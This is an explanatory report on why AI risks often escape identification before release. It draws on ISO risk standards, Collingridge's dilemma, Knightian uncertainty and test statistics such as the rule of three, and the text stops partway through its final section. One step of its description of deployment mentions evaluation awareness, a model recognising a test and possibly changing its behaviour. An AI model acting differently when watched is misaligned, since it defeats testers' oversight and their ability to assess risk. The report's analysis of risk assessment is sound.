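# Why AI risks are hard to identify in advance and are often recognised only after the fact

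## What it means to identify a risk before harm occurs

Risk identification is the part of risk management in which people try to work out what could go wrong with a product or activity before anything has happened. Bridge builders, makers of medical devices and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) all do it. This work is *ex ante*, meaning that it is done before a system is released or put to a new use. Knowledge gained afterwards is *ex post*. Some risks of AI systems have been discovered only ex post, and people disagree about whether this was because nobody could have found them sooner or because the search was poor. Deciding between these explanations requires some idea of what a good search looks like and what it needs to work with.

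The usual account of risk identification comes from two international documents. *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers any organisation and any type of risk. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), which ISO published with the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers safety specifically. Both are guidance, though the law in some places requires parts of the process. They define risk somewhat differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be positive. Guide 51 defines it as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviewed how well such standards fit AI and prioritised the safety definition, which is also the one used here.

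ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a live wire or a wet floor. A hazard's exposure is the people, assets and uses it can reach. With AI, people also worry about discrimination and deception, which are harder to describe in these terms.

### The stages of risk management

The manufacturer of an infusion pump, a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, begins with planning, which ISO calls scope, context and criteria. It writes down what the pump is for, who will operate it and where, and how much risk would be too much. ISO/IEC adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means uses the supplier did not intend but that result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A tired nurse typing 50 instead of 5.0 would be an example.

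The limit on risk can be a number. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Under ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

The next step is risk identification, which means finding, recognising and describing what could go wrong, including its sources, causes and possible consequences. ISO/IEC recommends going through every stage of a product's life, from installation to disposal. For the pump, this might identify a motor that runs too fast, air in the line, or a battery that fails while porters are moving the patient. Engineers have structured techniques for finding such risks, and they commonly record them in a list called the risk register. Every later stage works from that list, so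 if nobody thought of the battery failing, nobody will estimate how often it happens or fit an alarm for it.

In risk analysis, the manufacturer estimates how likely and how severe each identified risk is. ISO/IEC breaks the likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For example, suppose that 10,000 pumps each run for 1,000 hours a year, for a total of ten million hours of exposure. If a motor overruns once in ten million hours, the manufacturer should expect about one overrun a year. If a nurse or an alarm stops nine in ten overruns before the drug does damage, one patient will be harmed every ten years or so, and the severity of the harm will depend on the drug.

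Guide 51 includes identification in analysis, whereas ISO 31000 treats them as separate steps. Separating them is more useful here because failing to list a risk is a different mistake from estimating it incorrectly.

The manufacturer then compares the estimate with the criteria from the planning stage. This comparison is risk evaluation, and it can end in a decision to do nothing more, to reduce the risk, or to study it further. (AI companies use the word "evaluation" for something else, a test of a model. Such tests supply information for risk analysis.)

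Manufacturers mitigate risks above the limit in the order of priority set by ISO/IEC: a safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A pump whose motor physically cannot exceed a certain speed is better than one with an overspeed alarm, because alarms can fail. An alarm is still better than a warning in the manual, which users may never read. The risk that remains after mitigation is called residual risk. The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 included a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk, but the 2018 edition dropped both the note and the definition of the term. Residual risk therefore includes risk that the manufacturer has estimated and accepted, and may also include risk that nobody has examined.

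Risk identification continues after the first assessment. ISO describes managing risk as iterative, with new experience and knowledge leading to revisions at each stage, and ISO 14971 covers a medical device for its whole life, including the years after sale. In Guide 51, ISO/IEC defines "safe" as protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, and says that the many people who take it to mean protected from all hazards misunderstand the word. By that definition, a product can be safe on the day of its release and still hurt someone the next day through a hazard that nobody had recognised.

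### What the stages take for granted

The calculation for the pump worked because the manufacturer already knew a good deal. Ziosi and colleagues write that the classical techniques for finding hazards were developed around "bounded, deterministic systems". The pump is an example of such a system.

A pump with a motor, a tube, a battery and some software has clear boundaries, and its manufacturer knows which parts it made and which it bought. An AI model, however, can become a component in other companies' products, and those companies may train it further for their own purposes, which makes it hard to tell the producer from the user. Ziosi and colleagues found no standardised way of listing the resulting dependencies, and they expect blind spots where one system joins another.

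The pump also has a stated purpose, delivering drugs, so there are few ways a nurse can misuse it. The AI systems at issue here are general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey by 96 experts chaired by Bengio, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The intended use of such a system hardly limits what people can do with it, and according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems.

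Engineers can estimate the risk of a whole machine from its parts, because components such as motors and batteries fail in familiar ways and at rates known from long experience, but a language model has no parts with known failure rates. Its safeguards are also new. Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence on how well these safeguards work severely limited, and some have no sustained record in real use.

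The manufacturer can also learn from accidents, recalls and complaints involving earlier pumps. AI has incident databases, but many depend on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the recorded incidents may be those that drew the most public attention, which are not necessarily the most probable or the most severe.

These are differences of degree. A new type of pump has no accident record either, so its manufacturer has to reason from similar products. ISO/IEC cautions that the absence of an incident history does not necessarily imply a low risk. But the differences are large enough to have changed how AI companies set their criteria. Instead of a probability limit like aviation's one in a billion, they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which particular safeguards become necessary. A threshold describes what a model can do, so the likelihood and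 severity of harm still have to be worked out.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers differ in the details, but the usual order is roughly this:

1. The developer trains a large neural network on a huge collection of text, code and often images. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the network predicts the material well. The developer chooses the data and the method but does not write the resulting abilities one by one.
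2. Further training turns the network into a usable assistant. People rate its answers, automatic checks score its solutions to problems, and the model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some requests.
3. Staff, and sometimes outside experts, test the model. A test of its abilities or behaviour at this point is a pre-deployment evaluation. The effort that testers make to bring out what the model can do, through prompts, tools or extra training, is elicitation, and a model will look less able than it is if that effort is weak. Testers also have to reckon with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, which may change how it behaves.
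4. The developer releases the model in an app, through an interface for other companies' software, or as a file that anyone can download. From then on it handles production traffic, the real conversations and tasks of its users.
5. Users and other companies connect the model to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. With tools it can work as an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps.
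6. The developer updates the model, its standing instructions or its safeguards, and sooner or later replaces it.

The main risk assessment takes place at step 3, just before the decision to release, though developers may also test during training and after an update. Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on work by Touzet and colleagues, observe that frontier models are often assessed early in their life cycle, while many consequential harms emerge only after other people have built the models into applications and put them to use on a large scale. The pump is also assessed before sale, but it is still more or less the same device when it is used on the ward.

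Some of what happens after step 3 needs no new training. Bengio describes inference scaling, or giving a model more computing power for a given problem, which may overcome limits the model showed before. Testers may have given the model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will.

Bengio's survey itself faced the problem of timing on a small scale. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before the survey was published in January 2025, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did markedly better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

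### Three ways an assessment can fail

When harm follows an assessment, someone usually says that nobody saw it coming, which can mean several things. The categories below are a working scheme for sorting the evidence, devised for this report rather than taken from ISO or from Ziosi and colleagues.

An *unlisted risk* is a kind of harm that nobody had identified for a system when it was assessed. For example, parents might lock the kitchen cupboards but not foresee that their toddler could climb onto the open oven door and tip the cooker over.

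A *misjudged risk* is one that was identified in advance but given the wrong likelihood or severity. For example, a cyclist knows that the bridge on her route can ice over but thinks it rarely does, and she falls there twice in one winter.

An *unnoticed occurrence* is a harmful event that has happened but that nobody responsible has seen yet. For example, a pipe bursts in a holiday cottage in November, and the owners find the ruined floor at Easter. The detection lag is the time from a harmful event until someone able to act recognises it, in this case about five months.

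These cases need different remedies. A wider search for hazards might have identified the risk from the cooker, but it would not have helped the cyclist, who needed better figures, or the owners of the cottage, who needed a neighbour to check on it. A single event can also fall under more than one heading, since people seldom watch for a harm they haven't listed.

Whether a risk counts as identified depends heavily on how specifically the harm was described. If a register's single entry "misuse" were enough, hardly any risk from the users of an AI system would count as unlisted. A fairer rule is to count an entry only if it was specific enough for a tester to know what to look for, or a designer to know what to guard against. Some cases would still be doubtful. The rule also requires documents from before the event, because afterwards almost everyone can remember having worried about it.

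The evidence needs to show which of these failures happen with AI, how often, and whether anyone could have avoided them. Frequency is probably the hardest to establish, because a count of known failures leaves out those still unnoticed and means little without the number of assessments that turned out right. A reasonable test of whether a failure was avoidable is whether people could have found the risk with the information, methods and time available before release. This requires less than perfect foresight, but more than what a hurried team happened to do.

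## The conceptual argument: outcomes are not settled when the assessment is made

For some AI risks, it may be that no amount of time or care before release would have been enough, because part of what decided the outcome did not exist yet. Philosophers, lawyers and risk researchers have each made parts of this argument. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. People who assess a system before release can estimate only the harms they have listed, and they can list only harms they can work out from what they know at the time.
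2. The harm an AI system does depends on how the model behaves, what people use it for, what they change in it or connect to it, and how other people and systems respond.
3. At the time of the assessment, nobody can fully work out the model's behaviour from its design, and people have yet to make many of the choices about its use.
4. These open matters affect which kinds of harm can occur, as well as how often a known kind occurs.
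5. Therefore even a careful assessment is likely to miss some kinds of harm, and people will recognise some of these only after release.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, so most of the disagreement concerns steps 3 and 4. The conclusion is modest, since it would be true whether assessors caught nearly every risk or very few.

### What is still open at release

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers lack a complete blueprint of a language model's logic, because its behaviour comes from fitting its internal numbers to data. As a simpler example of fitting, suppose an estate agent has the prices of a hundred flats of between 30 and 100 square metres and draws a curve through them. Many different curves pass equally close to the points. They give similar prices for a flat of 60 square metres but may give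 very different prices for a house of 400, and the data can't show which is right. A language model is a far more complicated curve, and some of its users will give it prompts unlike anything in its data.

Training can also fit a model well to the wrong goal. In a 2024 law review article, Noam Kolt describes AI systems that complete a programmer's code. Researchers found that these systems were more likely to produce buggy code when the existing code contained bugs. Training had fitted them to continue code as people do, and people who write buggy code tend to keep writing it.

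Random sampling is another source of variation. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each step depends on the tokens already chosen, so one unlikely pick early in an answer can change everything after it. If a question produces a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, a tester who asks it a hundred times will almost certainly miss the problem, while a million users who each ask it once would get about ten harmful answers. Developers can remove most of this variation by always taking the most probable token, but they still won't know what the model will do with a prompt nobody has tried.

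*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) calls large language models "multi-hazard systems" because the harm from an error depends on the task. The same tendency to make things up can cause a misdiagnosis in one application and a stock market loss in another, and the people who trained the model may have had neither task in mind. Deliberate misuse, such as writing malware, adds further hazards.

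People also change models after release. When a company fine-tunes a model by training it further on its own material, it changes the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so the model in use is no longer quite the one the developer tested. Connecting a tool does not change those numbers, but it changes what the model's output can do. The words "delete everything in this folder" are harmless as text on a screen, but can delete the files if a program carries them out.

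Finally, a system interacts with people and other systems. Kolt attributes the large-scale risks he discusses to the interaction of complex social and technical systems, rather than to any single artefact. Even two very simple programs can interact badly in ways that a test of either one alone would not reveal. Suppose one bookseller's pricing program always charges 1 per cent less than a rival, while the rival's program always charges 27 per cent more than the first seller. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.27, or about 1.26, so a £20 book costs nearly £200 after ten rounds.

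Kolt also gives a real example involving people. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its answers began to appear on Stack Overflow, an online forum for computer programmers. They looked reliable but were often wrong, and the forum banned them because it could not check so many individually. Chatbots had made mistakes before, but ChatGPT's answers caused trouble because they took seconds to produce and much longer to check, and the checking fell to a forum that OpenAI did not run.

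### What research could settle, and what it could not

Once training ends, a model's internal numbers stay fixed until someone changes them. How it would respond to a given prompt is then a fact, though perhaps one that nobody knows. Touzet and colleagues call this incomplete knowledge epistemic uncertainty. They attribute it to the way developers train models, the lack of historical data, large gaps in risk analysis, and outside researchers' lack of access to those numbers. Some of this could change quickly, for example if developers granted access. But Touzet and colleagues consider the results of interpretability, the study of how models work inside, to be limited so far, and they expect the uncertainty to last as long as developers keep building models as they do now.

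Sampling an output from a model is like throwing a die, in that researchers can establish the odds without being able to predict the next result. Randomness means it takes a lot of work to find rare outputs, but it doesn't create new kinds of harm, since any output that can be sampled already had some probability in the model.

Future choices are different, because nobody could discover them by examining a model, however closely. A hospital that will connect a model to its appointment system in two years may not have thought of it yet, and the product it will use may not exist. The bookselling programs combine the two cases. An engineer who had both programs could simulate them together in an afternoon, but which programs will interact depends on what other people decide to install.

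Choices that nobody has made yet can still be predictable. A telephone company knows that calls will surge at New Year, without knowing who will ring whom, because it has records of earlier New Years. A new use of AI has no such record. But people can still influence choices before they are made. For example, Zanotti and colleagues suggest limiting the use of language models for medical diagnosis, which would prevent harm from diagnostic errors that nobody has individually identified.

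### Collingridge's dilemma and experimental technology

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), long before chatbots existed. Genus and Stirling (2018) give his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

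A technology becomes harder to control as other technologies and habits come to depend on it, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, control also becomes politically difficult because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it.

The numbered argument above is only about knowledge. Collingridge also considered how difficult and expensive it is to act on knowledge that comes late. If acting late is easy and cheap, late knowledge may be good enough. He therefore recommended corrigible technologies, in which people can discover and correct mistakes quickly and cheaply. From cases such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle, he listed warning signs that a technology is hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

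By these standards AI is a mixed case. Data centres are expensive and specialised, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can alter or withdraw it fairly quickly, even if companies that have built products on it will object. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it.

Genus and Stirling report that some critics find Collingridge's division into early and late stages too simple, because developers and users work out what a technology is for while it is still taking shape. This criticism seems fair for AI. Developers update their models often, so there may be a long period when people know something about the effects and can still change the product.

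Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, starts from the same dilemma in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He defines a technology as experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to assess its social benefits and risks straightforwardly on that basis. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, whereas a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only one respect. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but the waste must be stored safely for up to 10,000 years, and they have experience of only a small fraction of that period.

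By this definition, chatbots have become less experimental since 2022, at least for everyday uses. A new use, such as letting a model manage someone's bank account, would be more experimental because people would have almost no experience with it.

Van de Poel doubts that better anticipation can solve the problem, because surprises remain likely and people who try to imagine the future may be drawn to thrilling but improbable scenarios. His example is "grey goo", in which tiny self-replicating robots consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who developed the scenario, admitted that it was not very likely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. Van de Poel regards the introduction of an experimental technology as a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. He would rather people ran the experiment deliberately, by introducing the technology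 gradually and monitoring its effects.

### Why analysis after the event is limited too

Zanotti and colleagues write that analysis after the fact usually helps a great deal. Analysts can then see how large the harm was, whom it reached and what made those people vulnerable. They may still be unsure what would have happened without the technology, but they have far fewer facts to guess at.

Zanotti and colleagues, however, expect ex post analysis to be severely limited for language models. It deals with uses that have already caused trouble, and people keep finding new uses. For example, a hospital might carefully study what went wrong when its doctors used a model to write discharge letters. The study would help another hospital that wanted to use the model for letters, but it would be of little help to one that wanted the model to decide which patients to see first.

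An analysis of one use of a model is ex post for that use but still ex ante for every use that people haven't yet tried. The model may stay the same while people find new uses for it. This is easy to overlook if one equates ex ante with ignorance before release and ex post with knowledge after it.

Some risks may also appear only when a whole society uses a system, and a trial on a small group, which Zanotti and colleagues otherwise recommend, would miss them. The forum's trouble with ChatGPT was of this type, since a handful of wrong answers would have gone unnoticed.

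### Why a probability needs a list of events

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight kept the word "risk" for cases in which people can measure the chances and used "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot. One of his examples was champagne. Some bottles burst, but a producer knows from experience roughly what proportion will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone founding an entirely new type of business has no comparable cases to count. (Safety standards use "risk" more broadly than Knight did.)

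An unlisted harm is a worse problem than a missing record, because a probability is always the probability of something. A die has six faces, and the chances of the six add up to one. Now suppose that an assessor lists three kinds of harm for a model, A, B and C, and gives each a yearly probability *p* and a cost *s*. The expected loss is

*p*(A) × *s*(A) + *p*(B) × *s*(B) + *p*(C) × *s*(C).

A fourth kind of harm, which the assessor has not thought of, adds nothing to this sum. Leaving it out has the same effect as listing it with a probability of zero, though the assessor never judged it impossible.

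An assessor could add an entry for every risk not already listed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included one, "Something unforeseen", in his list of ways humanity might come to an end in *Existential Risks* (2002). He wrote that it would be foolish to be confident of having imagined every significant risk. An assessor could give this entry a probability, say 5 per cent, but the unknown harm might be a nuisance or a disaster, so there is no sensible estimate of severity to multiply by that probability.

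It is also hard to improve the guess. The usual method is Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of a hypothesis *H* in the light of evidence *E*:

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*).

The term *P*(*E* | *H*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If *H* is "the model has some hazard we haven't thought of", nobody can say how probable a particular test result would be. Assessors could instead count how often a hazard was missed in earlier models. That would give the 5 per cent some basis, provided the new model resembled the old ones.

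Some people conclude that "risk" is the wrong word. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainties, in which nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. Touzet and colleagues are more hopeful, and want assessors to build scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to a harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of the steps. They complain that published risk estimates seldom go beyond measuring what models can do.

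Fry and Touzet et al. could both be partly right. Scenarios can turn a vague worry into something people can estimate, and writing one may well bring other hazards to mind. But no assessor can be sure they have thought of every scenario.

Kolt is concerned with the most severe surprises, which he calls algorithmic black swans. He takes the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who popularised it for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain in hindsight. Kolt argues that progress in AI is hard to predict because larger models trained on more data sometimes acquire abilities that surprise their makers. He concludes that the risks those abilities bring are hard to predict too.

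One of his comparisons is the COVID-19 pandemic, a doubtful example of an unlisted risk because public-health agencies had warned of pandemics for many years. Most governments had prepared badly, so it was a misjudged risk in the terms used here. People who call an event a black swan may mean that nobody had thought of it, or that few had taken it seriously. Only the first meaning supports the argument about unlisted harms.

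### Four objections

The outcomes of any technology are not settled when it is assessed. Nobody who inspected the first motor cars, for example, could have listed suburban sprawl among the hazards. The argument doesn't require AI to be unique. Zanotti and colleagues count nanotechnologies and human enhancement drugs as possible experimental technologies, and accept that other technologies can cause many of the same hazards as language models.

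The reply is that AI's outcomes are less settled when it is assessed, because so many people can find new uses for a general-purpose model or alter it themselves. AI can also spread very fast. ChatGPT had a million users after five days, according to Zanotti and colleagues, and a hundred million within two months, according to Kolt. Early car makers sold perhaps a few hundred cars a year, so people had some time to learn from the first crashes.

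*Some AI risks can be known in advance.* In *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is Pointing*, O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024) largely accept Collingridge's warning but make an exception for risks that arise when a company profits by acting against society's interests. They cite online platforms that served their users well at first and exploited them later. Their research on Amazon found that the products in the most-clicked advertisements were on average 17 per cent more expensive and ranked 33 per cent lower by Amazon's own algorithms. Amazon disputes these conclusions and says they overstate limited data.

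An example chosen in hindsight does not prove that anyone could have foreseen the problem, but in this case there is evidence from before the event. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in a paper on their new search engine that they expected search engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over users. That prediction is specific enough for a tester to know what to look for.

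So the objection holds for this class of risks, and anyone who calls a harm unforeseeable should first check whether somebody stood to profit from it. The conclusion still holds, because the claim was only that assessors will miss some kinds of harm. Knowing a company's incentives is also little help in predicting accidents from which nobody profits, such as two pricing programs driving each other's prices up.

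One objection to step 4 is that the kinds of harm are predictable, even if the details may not be. An insurer knows that some houses will burn down without knowing which ones. On this view, people have long known that AI could deceive, discriminate, leak secrets or help criminals, and every new incident is one of these. This is probably the hardest objection to answer.

The list is always complete if its headings are broad enough, but then it is of little use. "Inaccurate answers" would have covered the trouble at Stack Overflow, but that entry probably would not have led a tester to ask who moderates programming forums. It is too vague to count under the rule proposed earlier, so the harm to the forum was still unlisted.

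Broad headings can still help people prepare. A hospital can keep spare beds without knowing which disease its patients will have. Kolt similarly argues that people can take concrete steps against AI risks they cannot predict, and he recommends that regulators try a range of strategies instead of relying on one. The objection therefore shows that people can prepare for some risks without identifying them, but not that every risk can be identified.

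A company whose product has hurt someone has a strong incentive to say that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The argument that some harms escape a careful assessment does not show that this particular harm did, or that the company's assessment was careful. The company would still have to show that a good search before release could not have found the risk.

Risks can also go unforeseen because people have done little to look for them, and a company that tests less will foresee fewer of them. Kolt writes that only about two per cent of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety, and that companies have limited incentive to prevent diffuse harms when others bear them.

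Genus and Stirling point to a kind of accountability that does not depend on foresight. People can ask innovators to answer for their motives and priorities, even when nobody could have foreseen the resulting harm in detail. A developer that accepts the argument also knows that surprises are likely, so surprise is a weak excuse if it did not prepare for them.

### When trial and error is not available

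Collingridge and van de Poel both fall back on trial and error where foresight fails. Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can change course afterwards. In discussing van de Poel's approach, *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article on biofuels, observes that calling something an experiment suggests it can be stopped.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. With such a risk there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to anticipate new types of threat and act before any of them has happened. But if the numbered argument is right, they cannot fully rely on anticipating these threats.

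A contributor to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) disputes that such risks deserve this much attention, arguing that humans are neither powerful enough to annihilate themselves nor too weak to recover from their mistakes. That may be true, but it is hard to be sure of. Bostrom's reasoning also applies to smaller harms that their victims cannot undo. Smaller failures of the same type might give some warning before an irreversible disaster, though nobody can count on that.

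Bostrom's earliest example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could not find out by trial and error, so they did the calculations, which indicated that it would not. They could do this because they understood the physics well enough to predict what would happen in conditions nobody had ever produced. By Touzet and colleagues' account, AI developers currently have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will do.

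## How much testing can rule out

Without a theory that predicts what a new model will do, developers mostly have to find out by running it. They can run it many times before release, but its users will run it far more often. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a typical set of test questions contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Elementary probability limits what a test with no failures can show, and the limit is the same for chatbots, aircraft software and surgery.

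### The chance of missing a rare failure

Suppose a developer holds 100,000 test conversations with a new chatbot and finds no failures. A failure here means one specific event that testers can recognise, such as the chatbot giving out another user's address. The developer expects users to hold a billion conversations with it in its first year.

Let *p* be the probability of a failure in any one conversation, so that the probability of a conversation without one is 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the probability of getting through *n* conversations without a failure is

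(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*np*),

where *e* is about 2.718. The approximation is very close when *p* is small.

Now suppose the chatbot fails once in 10 million conversations. With 100,000 tests, *np* is 0.01, and the developer has a 99 per cent chance of missing the failure. With a million tests, *np* is 0.1, and the chance of missing it is still about 90 per cent. Users would run into the failure about 100 times in their billion conversations.

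### What a clean record shows

In practice the developer doesn't know *p* and has to infer its possible values from the clean record. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting *e*^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the highest value not ruled out is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who may read too much into a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a true rate of 3 per cent. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the chatbot could still have a failure rate of 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures in a billion conversations.

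The 30,000 is an upper limit and not a forecast, since the true number could be zero. More tests bring the limit down, but only in proportion:

| Test conversations, all clean | Chance of missing a 1-in-10-million failure | Failures still possible in a billion conversations (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 90% | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 37% | 300 |
| 30 million | 5% | 100 |

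The 95 per cent describes how the method performs over many uses, not the chance that this chatbot's failure rate is below the limit. That chance also depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates the chance of future failure for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate. If a program has run for a time *t* without failing, they should give it an even chance of running for another *t* without failing. By the same formula, they should give the chatbot an even chance of getting through its next 100,000 conversations without failing, and only about 1 chance in 10,000 of getting through a billion.

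An observer who was more confident before the test would get better odds, but mostly because of that prior confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer tests a program for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million. To reach that conclusion, the observer more or less has to believe it before the test starts.

### Software that must almost never fail

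Engineers who build software for aircraft and power stations faced this problem decades before chatbots. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

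Programmers normally fix the bugs that tests reveal, so a program should become more reliable as testing goes on. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this improvement using data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first bug fix and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would make the program reliable enough, but finding the last of those bugs would alone take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures early, and those that remain cause failures less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

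Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent, using 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. AI developers who use one model to check another's answers should probably also expect the models to make mistakes together more often than if their mistakes were independent, especially if both learned from similar data.

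A developer could also point to its record. Again assuming no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight releases without trouble, the probability for the ninth would be 90 per cent. Even that figure assumes that the ninth model is similar to the other eight, and nobody at the time had a convincing way to measure similarity between pieces of software.

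When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, aviation's one-in-a-billion limit excluded software faults. The official guidance on aircraft software acknowledged that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, and it relied on good practice instead.

Extremely reliable software may still exist. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept to their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the telephone company knew this from running a great many switches. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers who achieved such reliability would not know it until the product had been through "a very great deal of operational use".

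These results depend on how fast people can test. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing could be enough for a system that receives only one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Looking back at their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit and accept that cheap computing has made far longer tests possible. A chatbot developer may well be able to afford 30 million automated conversations, which would have seemed impractical in 1993.

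### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much testing driverless cars would need. In the United States in 2013, road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

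Safety is easiest to demonstrate when the cars kill no one in testing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars do sometimes kill people, but 20 per cent less often than human drivers, a developer would need to drive them about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of demonstrating the difference. That would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, suggested getting round this by counting crashes instead of deaths, in a mailing-list post titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016). He reasoned that seat belts and air bags will keep preventing crashes from becoming fatal whether a person or a computer is driving. He estimated that about a million miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock give 1.6 million miles for crashes reported to the authorities, which their fleet would drive in about a month.

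This is a good reply for cars, unless driverless cars have an unusually deadly type of crash. It is harder to use for a chatbot, because nobody has established a similar link between its common failures and its worst ones. For example, a chatbot that rarely gets a date wrong might still leak people's addresses.

Driverless cars have since covered distances on this scale, but mostly while carrying passengers. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers had on the same routes. Waymo says its taxis drive over 4 million miles a week, so they probably passed 275 million miles that summer. The results look very good, although the taxis drive only on city streets that Waymo has mapped.

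Waymo's figures for a single city show how slowly such evidence builds up. Its taxis in Atlanta had covered over 5.4 million miles by the company's June 2026 update. Waymo estimates that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. The formula for missing a failure gives such a driver about a 30 per cent chance of having none (*e*^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30). Even a perfect record in Atlanta would therefore be weak evidence about the risk of the worst crashes. The city's record on air bags was more informative, because air bags go off more often.

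### What the calculation assumes

The formula (1 − *p*)^*n* assumes that tests are independent, that they come from the same mix of conversations as later use, and that testers recognise a failure when they see one. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI.

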